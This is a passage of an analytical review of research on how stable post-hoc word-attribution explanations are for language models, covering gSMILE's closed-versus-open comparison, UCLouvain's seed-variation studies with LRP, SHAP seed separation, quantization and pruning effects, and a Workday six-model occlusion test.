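The runs probably did not work this way. Dehghani and colleagues call their scheme "random sampling". They also report fits with 128 and 256 copies, and the word-count correction they apply to those fits implies a six-word prompt. Such a prompt has only 64 versions, so some must have appeared more than once. If a program draws 64 copies independently, with every version equally likely, it will include about 41 of the 64 versions on average, and a different selection each time.

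The choice of copies can change an explanation a lot. In an image example in *GLIME*, LIME explanations from two random seeds had a Jaccard index of only 0.38, despite using 16,384 samples each. But an image has far more possible alterations than a six-word prompt, so 16,384 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

GPT-3.5 probably received the same copies in all ten runs, perhaps because of a fixed random seed, and gave nearly the same answers each time. With 64 copies, the linear model's predictions missed the actual shifts by about 0.23 (root mean squared error). If each run had used a new random selection of copies, an error that large should have made a word's score vary with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, which is 0.23 divided by half the square root of 64. The reported figure is 0.0046, less than a tenth of that, assuming that both figures are in the same units.

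For Claude and Llama, the same calculation gives about 0.05, not far from their reported 0.033 and 0.066. Selecting new copies for each run could therefore explain much of their variation. But Dehghani and colleagues write that they "ran the same code" each time, and if that code kept the same copies for GPT-3.5, it presumably did for the other models too. On balance, the variation more likely comes from the models' answers.

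Even then, the cause could be the temperature setting, which the main text of the paper doesn't give for any of the models. One would expect nearly identical answers to an open-ended question at temperature 0, so if GPT-3.5 ran at 0 and the other two ran at a higher temperature, the comparison would mostly be between temperatures. If all three ran at 0, rounding differences on the servers could still have made long answers diverge.

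The standard deviations of the word scores depend partly on how much each model's answers shift when words are removed. A model whose answers shift little will have small word scores, which have less room to vary. The variance of the shifts can be calculated from the reported fits as the squared error divided by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance that the linear model explains. For GPT-3.5 with 64 copies, that is 0.0617/(1 − 0.3406), or 0.094, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.22 for Llama and 0.14 for Claude. Relative to these, the word scores varied by about 1.5% for GPT-3.5, 24% for Claude and 31% for Llama. Most of the twofold difference between Llama and Claude in the table therefore comes from the larger shifts in Llama's answers.

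Variation of this size can make conclusions from a single heatmap unreliable. Dehghani added "from men's perspective" or "from women's perspective" to the question about the meaning of life and compared the scores of the gendered words. GPT-3.5 tended to give "women" more weight than "men", while Llama sometimes gave more weight to one of the two. If Llama's scores have a standard deviation of 0.066 between runs, the difference between two scores from separate runs has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A gap of that size is not evidence of gender bias unless it persists over repeated runs.

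### What the stable scores leave out

GPT-3.5's scores were the most repeatable, but with 64 copies they described the model's behaviour least well. R² was 0.34 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 for Claude and 0.48 for Llama, so the word scores accounted for less than half of the variation in each model's answers. One likely reason is that a linear model adds the effects of individual words, while a word's actual effect can depend on the other words present. For example, deleting either "meaning" or "life" may change the answer completely, and deleting both cannot change it twice as much.

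Dehghani and colleagues suggest that more copies give a finer approximation, since GPT-3.5's weighted squared error fell from 0.0388 with 32 copies to 0.0116 with 256. But the fit became worse, with R² falling from 0.71 to 0.43. Together, these figures imply that the variance of the shifts fell from 0.134 to 0.020, so the error shrank because there was less variation to explain. A larger sample should not shrink the variance like this, so something else probably changed between the runs, such as the scaling of the distances.

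The explainer may also suit GPT-3.5 better than the other two models. Dehghani and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance after comparing several options on GPT-3.5 alone, where it gave an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for cosine similarity. They conclude that gSMILE is more stable than LIME, but the stability results they cite compare the three models under gSMILE and include no figures for LIME.

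Claude's explanations were the most plausible but the least stable, with the lowest Jaccard index after the edit. To measure plausibility, the team marked the key words in ten prompts and calculated how often gSMILE ranked a key word above an unmarked one. Claude scored 0.88, and GPT-3.5 and Llama each scored 0.84.

The paper tests "faithfulness" in an unusual way, by correlating the plausibility results with the models' published benchmark scores, on the reasoning that good explanations should track a model's competence. But a competent model can still get an unfaithful explanation. A correlation across only three models is also nearly meaningless, because it has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

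### One open model and two closed ones

The results on edited prompts do not support a divide between closed and open models. The two closed models differ by 0.18, whereas Claude and Llama differ by 0.01. In the repeated runs, both closed models varied less than the open one, but Claude's standard deviation was seven times GPT-3.5's, and Llama's was only twice Claude's. The one open model would also be the least stable of the three a third of the time by chance. Attributing any gap to openness would require knowing how much open models differ from each other, which a single open model cannot show.

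gSMILE treats every model as a black box, so it did not use Llama's published weights. Because it had the same access to all three models, differences in access cannot explain the results. The experiment also could not have detected whether open weights make explanations more stable by allowing exact probabilities or gradients.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta trained their models on different data with different methods, and size may matter by itself. "Llama 3.1 Instruct Turbo" appears to be a hosted version, since Meta's own release has no "Turbo" model, and hosts sometimes alter the weights they serve. With 60 copies, gSMILE took 373 seconds on Claude and 119 on Llama, so the services or the answers also differed. Any of these differences could affect stability, as could the unreported temperatures.

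Dehghani and colleagues do not claim that closed models are more stable. They suggest that Llama's scores vary because it is sensitive to phrasing, but the repeated runs all used the same phrasing, and Llama did no worse than Claude in the test that changed the prompt. The limitations they list are more convincing. Deleting a word can change the answer far more than it changes the prompt's meaning, which breaks the assumption of smooth behaviour behind a linear fit, and ungrammatical fragments can lead a model to make things up.

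OpenAI and Anthropic released their models in 2023, and Meta released its model in 2024. All three are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about these companies' current models. Dehghani's thesis reprints the same results, and no independent replication appears to exist. The code is public, and a new run with a fixed temperature and all 64 versions of the prompt would show how much of the variation comes from the models' answers.

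## The same model trained many times

The gSMILE comparison used one copy of each model, so it couldn't measure how much a model's explanations depend on randomness in training. A group at UCLouvain in Belgium has measured this by training the same small model hundreds of times, changing only the random seed.

### Two hundred copies of one classifier

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, started from two open-weight language models, RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. Both had been pre-trained on a large body of text to learn general patterns of language. The team then fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on a specific task, here sorting texts into two classes. They did this 200 times for each task with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The seed controlled the order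 of the training texts, the starting weights of the new final layers that output the class, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

Copies that differ in accuracy might well give different explanations, so the team kept 100 copies whose accuracies did not differ significantly. The test compares the best accuracy a with the worst accuracy b on n test texts:

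z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average of a and b

A set of copies passes if z is no higher than 1.96. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of CamemBERT by the same group, used the same test. The accuracy of its 200 copies on 1,000 news articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, which gives z = 5.0 and fails. The best 100 ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%, which gives z = 1.94 and only just passes. The best of these "equivalent" copies still labels 12 more articles correctly than the worst, and a larger test set could show a significant difference between them.

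The team also kept only texts that all the copies labelled alike, so every explanation of a text concerns the same answer.

The explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the model's output, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two neurons contributed to it in a ratio of two to one, they get 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and at the input each word gets a score. The version for transformers also uses gradients and attention weights, so it requires access to the model's internals. Because LRP involves no sampling, one copy of the model always produces the same explanation for the same text, and any difference between copies must come from training.

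### Measuring agreement among many explanations

To measure stability, Loncour and colleagues take one copy's explanation and correlate it with the average of the other copies' explanations. They repeat this for every copy and average the results, which gives the mean correlation with the mean explanation. This value is 1 if all the explanations have the same pattern and around 0 if they are random.

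Suppose, with invented scores, that three copies explain their label for "John walked home yesterday":

| Copy | John | walked | home | yesterday | Correlation with the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.37 |

The mean of copy B's and copy C's scores is (0.35, 0.15, 0.10, 0.40). Its correlation with copy A's scores, calculated as for the film review, is 0.06/√(0.27 × 0.065), or 0.45. Repeating this for B and C and averaging the three correlations gives 0.19.

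A and B agree almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but C differs from them enough to bring the average down. Each copy has to be left out of the mean it is compared with, because including C in its own mean would raise its correlation from −0.37 to 0.20.

With many copies, the measure is higher than the correlation between any two of them, because averaging removes most of the noise from one side of the comparison. If every explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise of the same size, the measure is roughly the square root of the correlation between two copies. A value of 0.7 would then mean that two copies correlate at only about 0.49.

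Bogaert and colleagues (2024) estimated the correlation between individual copies' explanations more directly. For the 100 most accurate copies, it was 0.15 on one news text and 0.42 on another. For all 200 copies, it was 0.15 and 0.39, so selecting the most accurate ones hardly made the explanations more similar. Three copies correctly labelled an article about a parliamentary motion as news, but two of them put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the third highlighted "parties", "government" and "the European Union".

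The group had previously measured stability with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how much the mean explanation varies from word to word, and the noise is how much each word's score varies from copy to copy, averaged over the words. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, showed that this ratio can miss complete disagreement about which words matter. Here is an invented case of the problem they describe, with two copies, P and Q:

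| | Copy P | Copy Q | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| After the swap | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 6 | 1.25 | 0.12 |

The two copies have swapped scores for the second and fourth words. The mean explanation is still (2, 3, 4, 5), with a variance of 1.25. Each word's two scores are still 1 above and 1 below their mean, so their variance is still 1. The ratio therefore stays the same, but the agreement between P and Q nearly disappears.

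Correlation has a limitation too, since it doesn't detect a constant difference between scores. Before the swap, P scores every word 2 points higher than Q does, but the correlation is still perfect. Bogaert and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest using correlation to compare texts, models or tasks, and box plots of each word's scores to inspect a single text.

### Which explanations depend on the seed

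Explanations were most stable on a task where one word determines the class. Loncour and colleagues made 10,000 ten-word sentences, with "John" in every sentence of one class and "James" in the same position in every sentence of the other. All the copies of the model reached 100% accuracy, LRP gave a high score only to the name, and the mean correlation was close to 1.

Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered the correlation slightly. The difference was statistically significant for 79 of the 80 texts, though with 100 copies per text even a tiny difference can be significant. The researchers suggest that the models learn faint relations between words that have nothing to do with the class, and that these relations show up in the LRP explanations.

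Replacing "James" with a random word had a larger effect. The second class now had no marker of its own, so a model could recognise it only by the absence of "John". The mean correlation for this class was around 0.7.

Attribution methods handle absence badly because they can score only the words that are present. If a sentence doesn't contain "John", deleting any of its words won't change that, so leave-one-out would score every word at about zero, which is correct but uninformative. LRP can't score every word near zero because its conservation rule requires it to distribute the full relevance of the output among the words present. On average, the highest scores went to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

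So the 0.7 correlation probably reflects shared tendencies related to position more than shared evidence. The mean explanation was also flatter for this class, which a correlation does not measure. A direct test of absence would add "John" to the sentence and check whether the label changes.

Stability differed more between real tasks than between these artificial ones. Loncour and colleagues compared sorting the news articles into news and opinion, which the models do with about 96% accuracy, and sorting abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into astrophysics and number theory, which they do with 99.8% accuracy. Stability differed significantly between the two tasks, and the team attributes the gap to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary. Astrophysics and number theory papers share few technical terms, whereas an opinion piece can use much the same words as a news report.

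This is plausible, but the abstracts are also in English and average 148 tokens, while the articles are in French and average 339, and the team used a different pre-trained model for each language. *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, a master's thesis by Loncour (2025), compared the news task with sorting French film reviews into positive and negative, and found no link between a task's difficulty and the stability of its explanations. It did find that the length and coherence of a text affect stability.

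The stability of explanations also depends on how much of the network the seed can alter. Bogaert and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of CamemBERT in full and froze all but the final layers of others. Explanations varied much less across the frozen copies. For one 51-word text, the seven highest-scoring words from each of the 100 frozen copies included only ten different words in total, while those from the fully trained copies included most of the text.

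Fine-tuning may therefore understate how much explanations would vary if someone trained a model from scratch, because every copy inherits the same pre-trained weights and only the new final layers start from random ones. Experiments on tables and images give this some support. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch, varying the starting weights, the data order or the dropout one at a time. Changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features on tables, but the differences between the three sources were smaller on images.

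### Human readers disagree too

*Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree better than the copies do about why a text is news or opinion. It compared 42 French speakers, 26 of them journalism students, with 100 fine-tuned copies of CamemBERT. The participants classified ten short excerpts from Belgian newspapers and a news website, then highlighted the words behind their decisions, using three colours to show how important each word was. The same mean correlation measured agreement within each group.

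When the researchers kept only the most important word in each explanation, the annotators agreed with one another more than the models did. When they counted every word, the models' agreement rose sharply and in some cases exceeded the annotators'. An explanation that highlights only one word therefore shows readers the part that is most sensitive to the seed.

Annotators were also somewhat more consistent on opinion pieces, perhaps because subjective language gives them clear cues, while models were more consistent on news. As more words were counted, the models' correlation levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 on news, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 on opinion. In one case, 57 of the 100 copies mislabelled an opinion piece that all 42 annotators labelled correctly.

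This comparison favors the annotators, because the researchers drew the ten excerpts from the 16 (out of 60) that all the students had classified the same way. The formats also differ, since people left most words blank, whereas LRP scores every word. Converting the LRP scores to the same four levels made the models' pattern of agreement look more like the humans', but as Bogaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge, tied scores alone can raise a correlation.

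Human disagreement also differs from seed sensitivity. Two readers may have different reasons for the same judgement, and each can report their own. But someone who receives a single model's explanation cannot know that another seed would have produced different reasons for the same decision.

### Separating the model's randomness from the explainer's

LRP gives the same scores every time, so the UCLouvain studies could attribute all variation to training. With a sampling method such as SHAP, retraining the model and rerunning the explainer both change the scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by giving the model and the explainer their own seeds and varying one at a time. It uses tables with 8 to 16 columns, such as income or credit history, so its results are only indirect evidence about text.

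In this setting, SHAP estimates the effect of removing a feature by replacing its value with values from a random sample of other people's records. The explainer seed mainly determines which records are sampled.

| Dataset | Records | Main source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | model seed |
| German Credit | 988 | model seed |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | explainer seed |

Two training runs can produce rather different models when there are few records. Models trained on tens of thousands of records are much alike, but SHAP still used a sample of only 100 records, so its own noise became the larger part of the variation between explanations. Hwang and colleagues also attribute the income result to high-dimensional data, which is hard to accept because the income dataset has eight features and German Credit has sixteen.

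The results again depended on the measure. The explanations often appeared stable when measured by Euclidean distance, but their top features often overlapped only about as much as in the researchers' model of randomly perturbed rankings. In German Credit, one feature clearly ranked first and those below it were nearly tied, so slight noise was enough to reorder them, even when confidence in the prediction was high.

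Explainers for text usually delete or mask words instead of borrowing values from other records, so the balance between the two sources could be quite different for a language model. The two-seed design would still work, though. Without it, a study that retrains a model and reruns LIME with a new seed each time will count LIME's noise as an effect of training.

### Compressed and adapted versions of a model

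Developers also change models deliberately after training. They can reduce a model's numerical precision (quantization), train a smaller "student" model to imitate it (distillation), or train it to follow requests (instruction tuning). Each could change attributions even if accuracy stays the same, but few studies have measured this directly in language models.

The clearest comparison for quantization is *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which measured how quantizing five image classifiers changed the heatmaps from LIME and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Accuracy changed little for the most part, while the heatmaps changed moderately. In one model, EfficientNet-B0, the LIME explanations broke down completely at 4-bit precision but the Grad-CAM heatmaps changed only moderately, so the size of the effect depended on the explainer.

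Studies of quantized language models have measured other properties of attributions. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used integrated gradients to count the neurons that contributed most to answers. Going from 16 to 4 bits lowered the count from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B and raised it from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B. These totals do not show whether the same neurons or input words remained important. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes a small test of importance scores that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote when prompted. Quantization made the scores less faithful on average, especially in the smaller models, but this does not show how many of the scores changed.

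The most direct evidence on word scores in compressed language models comes from pruning, which removes parts of the network. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared the top-ranked tokens before and after. With one layer removed from Mistral 7B, the tokens LIME ranked highest on a set of science questions were almost unchanged. The overlap generally shrank as they removed more layers, though not for every model and dataset.

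Faithfulness changed less predictably. Removing one attention layer from Llama 3 8B left its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions at 82%, but the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness rose back to 0.342.

Pruning and quantization both start from trained weights, so seed variation cannot explain the resulting changes in attributions. The right control is to rerun the explainer on the original model. The near-complete overlap after removing one layer of Mistral suggests that LIME's own noise was small in that test.

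Distillation is harder to assess because training the student introduces new randomness. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) found that student image classifiers had explanations more like their teacher's when training also rewarded similar explanations. This shows that developers can train for resemblance, but not how much ordinary distillation changes a language model's word scores. There appear to be no measurements of how instruction tuning changes attributions.

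### How big a difference between models has to be

Suppose two copies of model A correlate at 0.40, two copies of model B at 0.50, and a copy of A with a copy of B at 0.36. The low correlation between A and B is not strong evidence that they use different words, because two copies of A hardly agree any better with each other.

A standard formula, Spearman's correction for attenuation, estimates how well the average explanations of A and B would agree if one could train unlimited copies of each:

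correlation between A and B / √(correlation within A × correlation within B)

Here the estimate is 0.36/√(0.40 × 0.50), or about 0.80, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the seeds. If the correlation between A and B were 0.15 instead, the estimate would be 0.34, and the models would differ by much more than chance in training could explain. The formula assumes that the seed effects are independent, and the estimates would be rough with only a few copies of each model.

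Outsiders cannot measure how much a closed model's explanations vary between training runs, because they cannot retrain it. They can fine-tune several copies of an open-weight model from the same starting point, but repeating the pre-training of a large model is too expensive for almost everyone. CamemBERT has 110 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the explanations of models hundreds of times larger depend as much on the seed. Comparisons between model families that use one released version of each do not measure variation between training runs.

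Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A bank choosing between two particular models can compare their explanations directly, because its customers will only get explanations from the copy it chooses. But a researcher who wants to attribute a difference in explanations to the models' size, architecture or openness has to show that the difference is larger than retraining either model would produce.

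## Model size and architecture in a six-model occlusion test

The gSMILE comparison included only one open model, so it could not show how much open models differ from each other. In a Workday study, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one explainer on six open-weight models. After an edit to the text, the top-ranked word changed in about 8% of cases for the most stable model and 48% for the least stable. The study cannot compare open models with closed ones because it tested only open models. But with a range this wide, the result of such a comparison could depend on which open model the researchers pick.

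### Six models and 18 edits

Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read the whole text at once and so can use the words both before and after each token. A small final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. The other four, two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Zhang and colleagues prompted the decoders to name a label, then took each label's share of the next-token probability.

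They queried all six as if through an API, using only the label probabilities. The explainer was leave-one-out. The decoders ran at temperature 0.

The texts were 200 film-review snippets (SST-2), 200 news items in four topics (AG News) and 200 full-length film reviews (IMDB). Each text went through six kinds of edit: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Each kind had three strengths, which were 5%, 10% and 20% of the characters or words, except for translation, which rewrites the whole text. The 18 settings, 600 texts and six models give 64,800 cases. Every model got the same edited texts.

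| Model | Parameters | Flip rate, SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Average, label unchanged | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
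| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

Top-five overlap is the Jaccard index of the five highest-scoring words before and after the edit. If one of the five words changes, the index falls from 1 to 0.67, so the encoders lost more than one of their top five words per text on average.

The second-to-last column controls for changed answers. A model that changes its answer should change its explanation too, so Zhang and colleagues recalculated the flip rates using only cases where the label stayed the same. The decoders' rates fell a little and the encoders' hardly changed, which slightly widened the gap between them.

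| Edit | Encoders' flip rate | Decoders' flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Swapping or deleting characters (implied by the averages) | roughly 0.6 | roughly 0.15 |
| Synonyms, translation and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that meaning-preserving edits are fairly harmless for both kinds of model. But the last row is odd. Translating a text into German and back can change many words at once, yet the encoders' top word changed only about 3% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for typos. Perhaps many texts came back almost unchanged, but the paper has no count of the words translation changed. Some of the milder word edits may also have done nothing, because the number of words to edit was rounded down, and 5% of a snippet with fewer than 20 words rounds down to zero.

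### Larger models in the same family

Llama's flip rate was 45% lower at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and Qwen's was 19% lower at 14 billion than at 7 billion. These are the cleanest comparisons in the study because the model family, prompt and software stay the same within each pair. Size is the obvious explanation, although a developer may also train a larger model somewhat differently.

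Llama improved on all three datasets. Qwen's gain came almost entirely from AG News, where the rate fell from 0.127 to 0.051. On SST-2 it fell only from 0.148 to 0.146.

The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For the smaller Qwen on IMDB, the 95% interval runs from 0.156 to 0.180, the width expected from 3,600 independent cases. But the cases came from only 200 reviews, each edited 18 ways, and a review with two nearly tied words may flip under many of the edits. In the worst case, where all 18 edits of a review give the same result, the interval should be about four times as wide. Llama's average improvement is large enough to survive even that correction, but Qwen's isn't.

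Zhang and colleagues recommend the 70-billion-parameter model for audits and compliance, at 636 times the cost of BERT, and the 7–8-billion-parameter models for customer-facing uses, at 64 times. These multiples match the ratios of the parameter counts (70 billion divided by 110 million is 636), so they are apparently not measured costs.

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of the encoder DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters. It measured faithfulness and plausibility, not stability. The largest version had the most faithful LIME explanations on all three datasets by the comprehensiveness test, but the gain was well beyond the margin of error on only one, a set of commonsense questions, where the score rose from 0.304 to 0.391. Overlap with the words that human annotators had marked stayed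 flat or fell slightly. The faithfulness gain may partly reflect confidence, because a more confident model's probability has further to fall when words are removed.

### Encoders against decoders

The decoders' average flip rate was 0.125, 73% lower than the encoders' 0.470. This difference cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the largest encoder. The two groups also differ in their training data and the software that ran them, and the encoders classified with a dedicated final layer while the decoders followed a prompt.

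Size is a serious confound because, by a rough calculation, it alone could account for the whole gap between RoBERTa and Llama. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, Llama's flip rate fell by about 17% for each doubling in size. RoBERTa is six doublings smaller than the 8-billion Llama. If the same trend held at smaller sizes, a Llama of RoBERTa's size would have a flip rate of 0.150/0.83⁶, or about 0.46, close to RoBERTa's actual rate of 0.465. The closeness of the match is surely luck, since a trend drawn through two points is unreliable when extended this far.

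An earlier version of the paper reported nearly equal flip rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and cited this as confirmation that the advantage was architectural. But comparing two decoders of similar size cannot show whether the advantage comes from architecture or size. The July 2026 revision drops the claim and lists the confound as a limitation.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that encoders do worse on long texts because their two-way attention spreads importance over more words. A direct test would fine-tune a small decoder, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on the same data as BERT and compare the two, ideally with several seeds each, since retraining alone can change an encoder's explanations. According to Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues compared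 a 13-billion-parameter decoder with a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa and found no clear effect of size on plausibility or faithfulness, with results depending mostly on the dataset and the attribution method.

### Forced flips and shifted positions

Deleting words can remove the top word, which forces a flip. When 5%, 10% or 20% of the words are deleted at random, this happens in about 11.7% of cases on average. That would account for more than half of the decoders' flip rate of 0.198 under deletion, but only a small part of the encoders' 0.834. In the remaining cases, the top word lost its place about 9% of the time in decoders and 81% in encoders, so forced flips make the two groups look more alike than they are.

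The way the study counts flips is a bigger worry. Its formula identifies the top word by its position in the text, so, taken literally, deleting an earlier word counts as a flip even if the same word stays on top. Suppose an edit deletes four words from a 40-word text whose top word is at a random position. The top word keeps its position only if all four deleted words come after it, which happens 18% of the time. A perfectly stable explanation would still be counted as flipping in 82% of cases, close to the encoders' actual rate.

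If that reading is right, the decoders' rate of 0.198 is hard to explain unless their top word was usually at or near the start of the text, where deletions rarely change its position.

The software may have compared spellings instead. But then a typo in the top word would count as a flip, and when 10% of characters change, a six-letter word has a 47% chance of containing at least one typo. Yet the decoders flipped in only about 15% of the character-level cases. Or the software may have tracked each word through the edit, in which case neither problem arises and the decoders' stability could be genuine. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which method they used, and it is unclear how any of these methods would handle a text translated into German and back.

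### Ties that go to the first word

The rule for ties could often put the decoders' top word at the start of the text. When several words share the highest score, the study picks one by a fixed rule, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of picking the leftmost. They adopted the rule to keep arbitrary ordering from inflating the flip rate, but the rule could also make the flip rate too low.

In a news item about a football match, almost every word may be redundant, so leave-one-out could give them all a score of zero. The rule would then pick the first word both before and after the edit, and the study would count this empty explanation as stable. The top-five overlap would not reveal the problem either, because both top-five lists would contain the first five words.

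Exact ties are unlikely if the probabilities have many decimal places, but the decoders ran on Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Ollama's current documentation page, *Generate a response*, describes an optional setting that returns log-probabilities for a chosen number of the most likely tokens. If that list includes "sports" but none of the other three topics, and the analyst's program counts the missing labels as zero, "sports" has a probability of exactly 1 after rescaling, even if the other topics had small nonzero probabilities. Most deletions would leave it at 1, so they would tie. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they handled missing labels, so this may not have happened.

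If one model's small probabilities were cut off, an equally confident encoder would have got the opposite result. The encoder's final layer always gives a probability for every label, so the words would have tiny but unequal scores, such as 0.00002 and 0.00001, and any edit could reorder them. Two models with the same confidence could then have very different flip rates because of the cutoff.

Zhang and colleagues present the control for unchanged labels partly as a check on whether overconfidence explains the results. It does not settle that question, because it holds only the label constant, and a model whose probabilities barely move easily meets that condition.

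The same doubt applies to the size effect, since larger models may be more confident and so have more ties. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's flip rate on AG News was 0.031. If the software tracked words through the edits, forced flips from deletion would account for about 0.019 of that, leaving 0.012 for the other deletions and all the typos, shuffles, synonyms and translations. Llama may be that steady on news items, which are full of topical words, but many ties would produce much the same figure.

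Reporting how often the top score was tied, and how often the first word received it, would answer the question. Scores based on log-odds would also help, because they magnify small changes near certainty. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is 0.0009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds. Shilpika and colleagues also caution that occlusion results depend on whether a word is masked or replaced, and BERT, unlike the decoders, learned to handle a special mask token during pre-training.

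### An encoder whose label never changed

RoBERTa's label consistency across all edits was 1.000 on each of the three datasets, which means at most one label changed among the 3,600 cases in each. BERT scored 1.000 on SST-2 and just under 0.99 on the other two, while the decoders averaged between 0.961 and 0.985. Zhang and colleagues call this an "Inconsistency Paradox", in which a model's label is robust while its reasoning is unstable.

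Other researchers have found encoders to be much more fragile. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, fine-tuned BERT and replaced random characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The table gives BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, at the noise strengths that the Workday study used.

| Characters replaced | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 0.93 |
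| 5% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The training texts contained the same proportion of typos, so the model should have been prepared for them. Kumar and colleagues blame BERT's vocabulary, which splits a misspelling like "natuee" into fragments unrelated to "nature".

Word edits give similar results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), the accuracy of a larger version of RoBERTa on film reviews fell from 94.0% to 74.5% after word deletion, and to 77.5% after a change in word order. *ShufText* (2021) shuffled the words of texts that a fine-tuned BERT had classified correctly, and BERT's label stayed the same for 83% of the texts in one dataset and 67% in another. These edits differ from Workday's, and a full shuffle is harsher than a local one, but it is still surprising for a classifier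 to change at most one label in 3,600 cases.

The encoders may have barely been classifying, which could explain the paradox of a constant label with an unstable explanation. A model that labels every review "positive" is perfectly consistent, but deleting a word would still shift its probabilities slightly, for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The resulting scores would be small and easy to reorder. This could happen if someone loaded the pre-trained BERT and never trained its final layer.

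Accuracy figures would rule this out, because a constant classifier would get only about 50% on the film reviews and 25% on the four news topics. Zhang and colleagues do not report the encoders' accuracy, give details of their fine-tuning, or link to any code. Workday's publications page lists the paper but does not mention a code release. The models and datasets are public, so anyone could repeat the test, but nobody can inspect the original run.

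The encoders' flip rate of about 0.47 is well below the 0.95 expected from a random choice among 20 words, but that may not mean they had learned anything. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the models performed at chance level, yet their top-ranked tokens were not spread randomly. With plain gradients, for example, ModernBERT's top token was very often the first one. The patterns depended on the attribution method, the model and the seed. Leave-one-out was not among the six methods they tried, but their results show that a classifier can have systematic explanations without having learned its task.

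### The same model under LIME

Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 cases with BERT and SST-2 to check whether the encoders' instability was specific to leave-one-out. LIME had a higher flip rate than leave-one-out on the same cases (0.744 against 0.589) and a slightly lower top-five overlap (0.513 against 0.549). They conclude that the instability is inherent in the architecture.

The comparison shows that BERT's top word is unstable under two explainers, but it does not include LIME results for a decoder, so we don't know whether the gap between encoders and decoders would be as large under LIME or whether the six models would stay in the same order. The LIME figure also includes sampling noise, which a rerun on unedited text would have measured.

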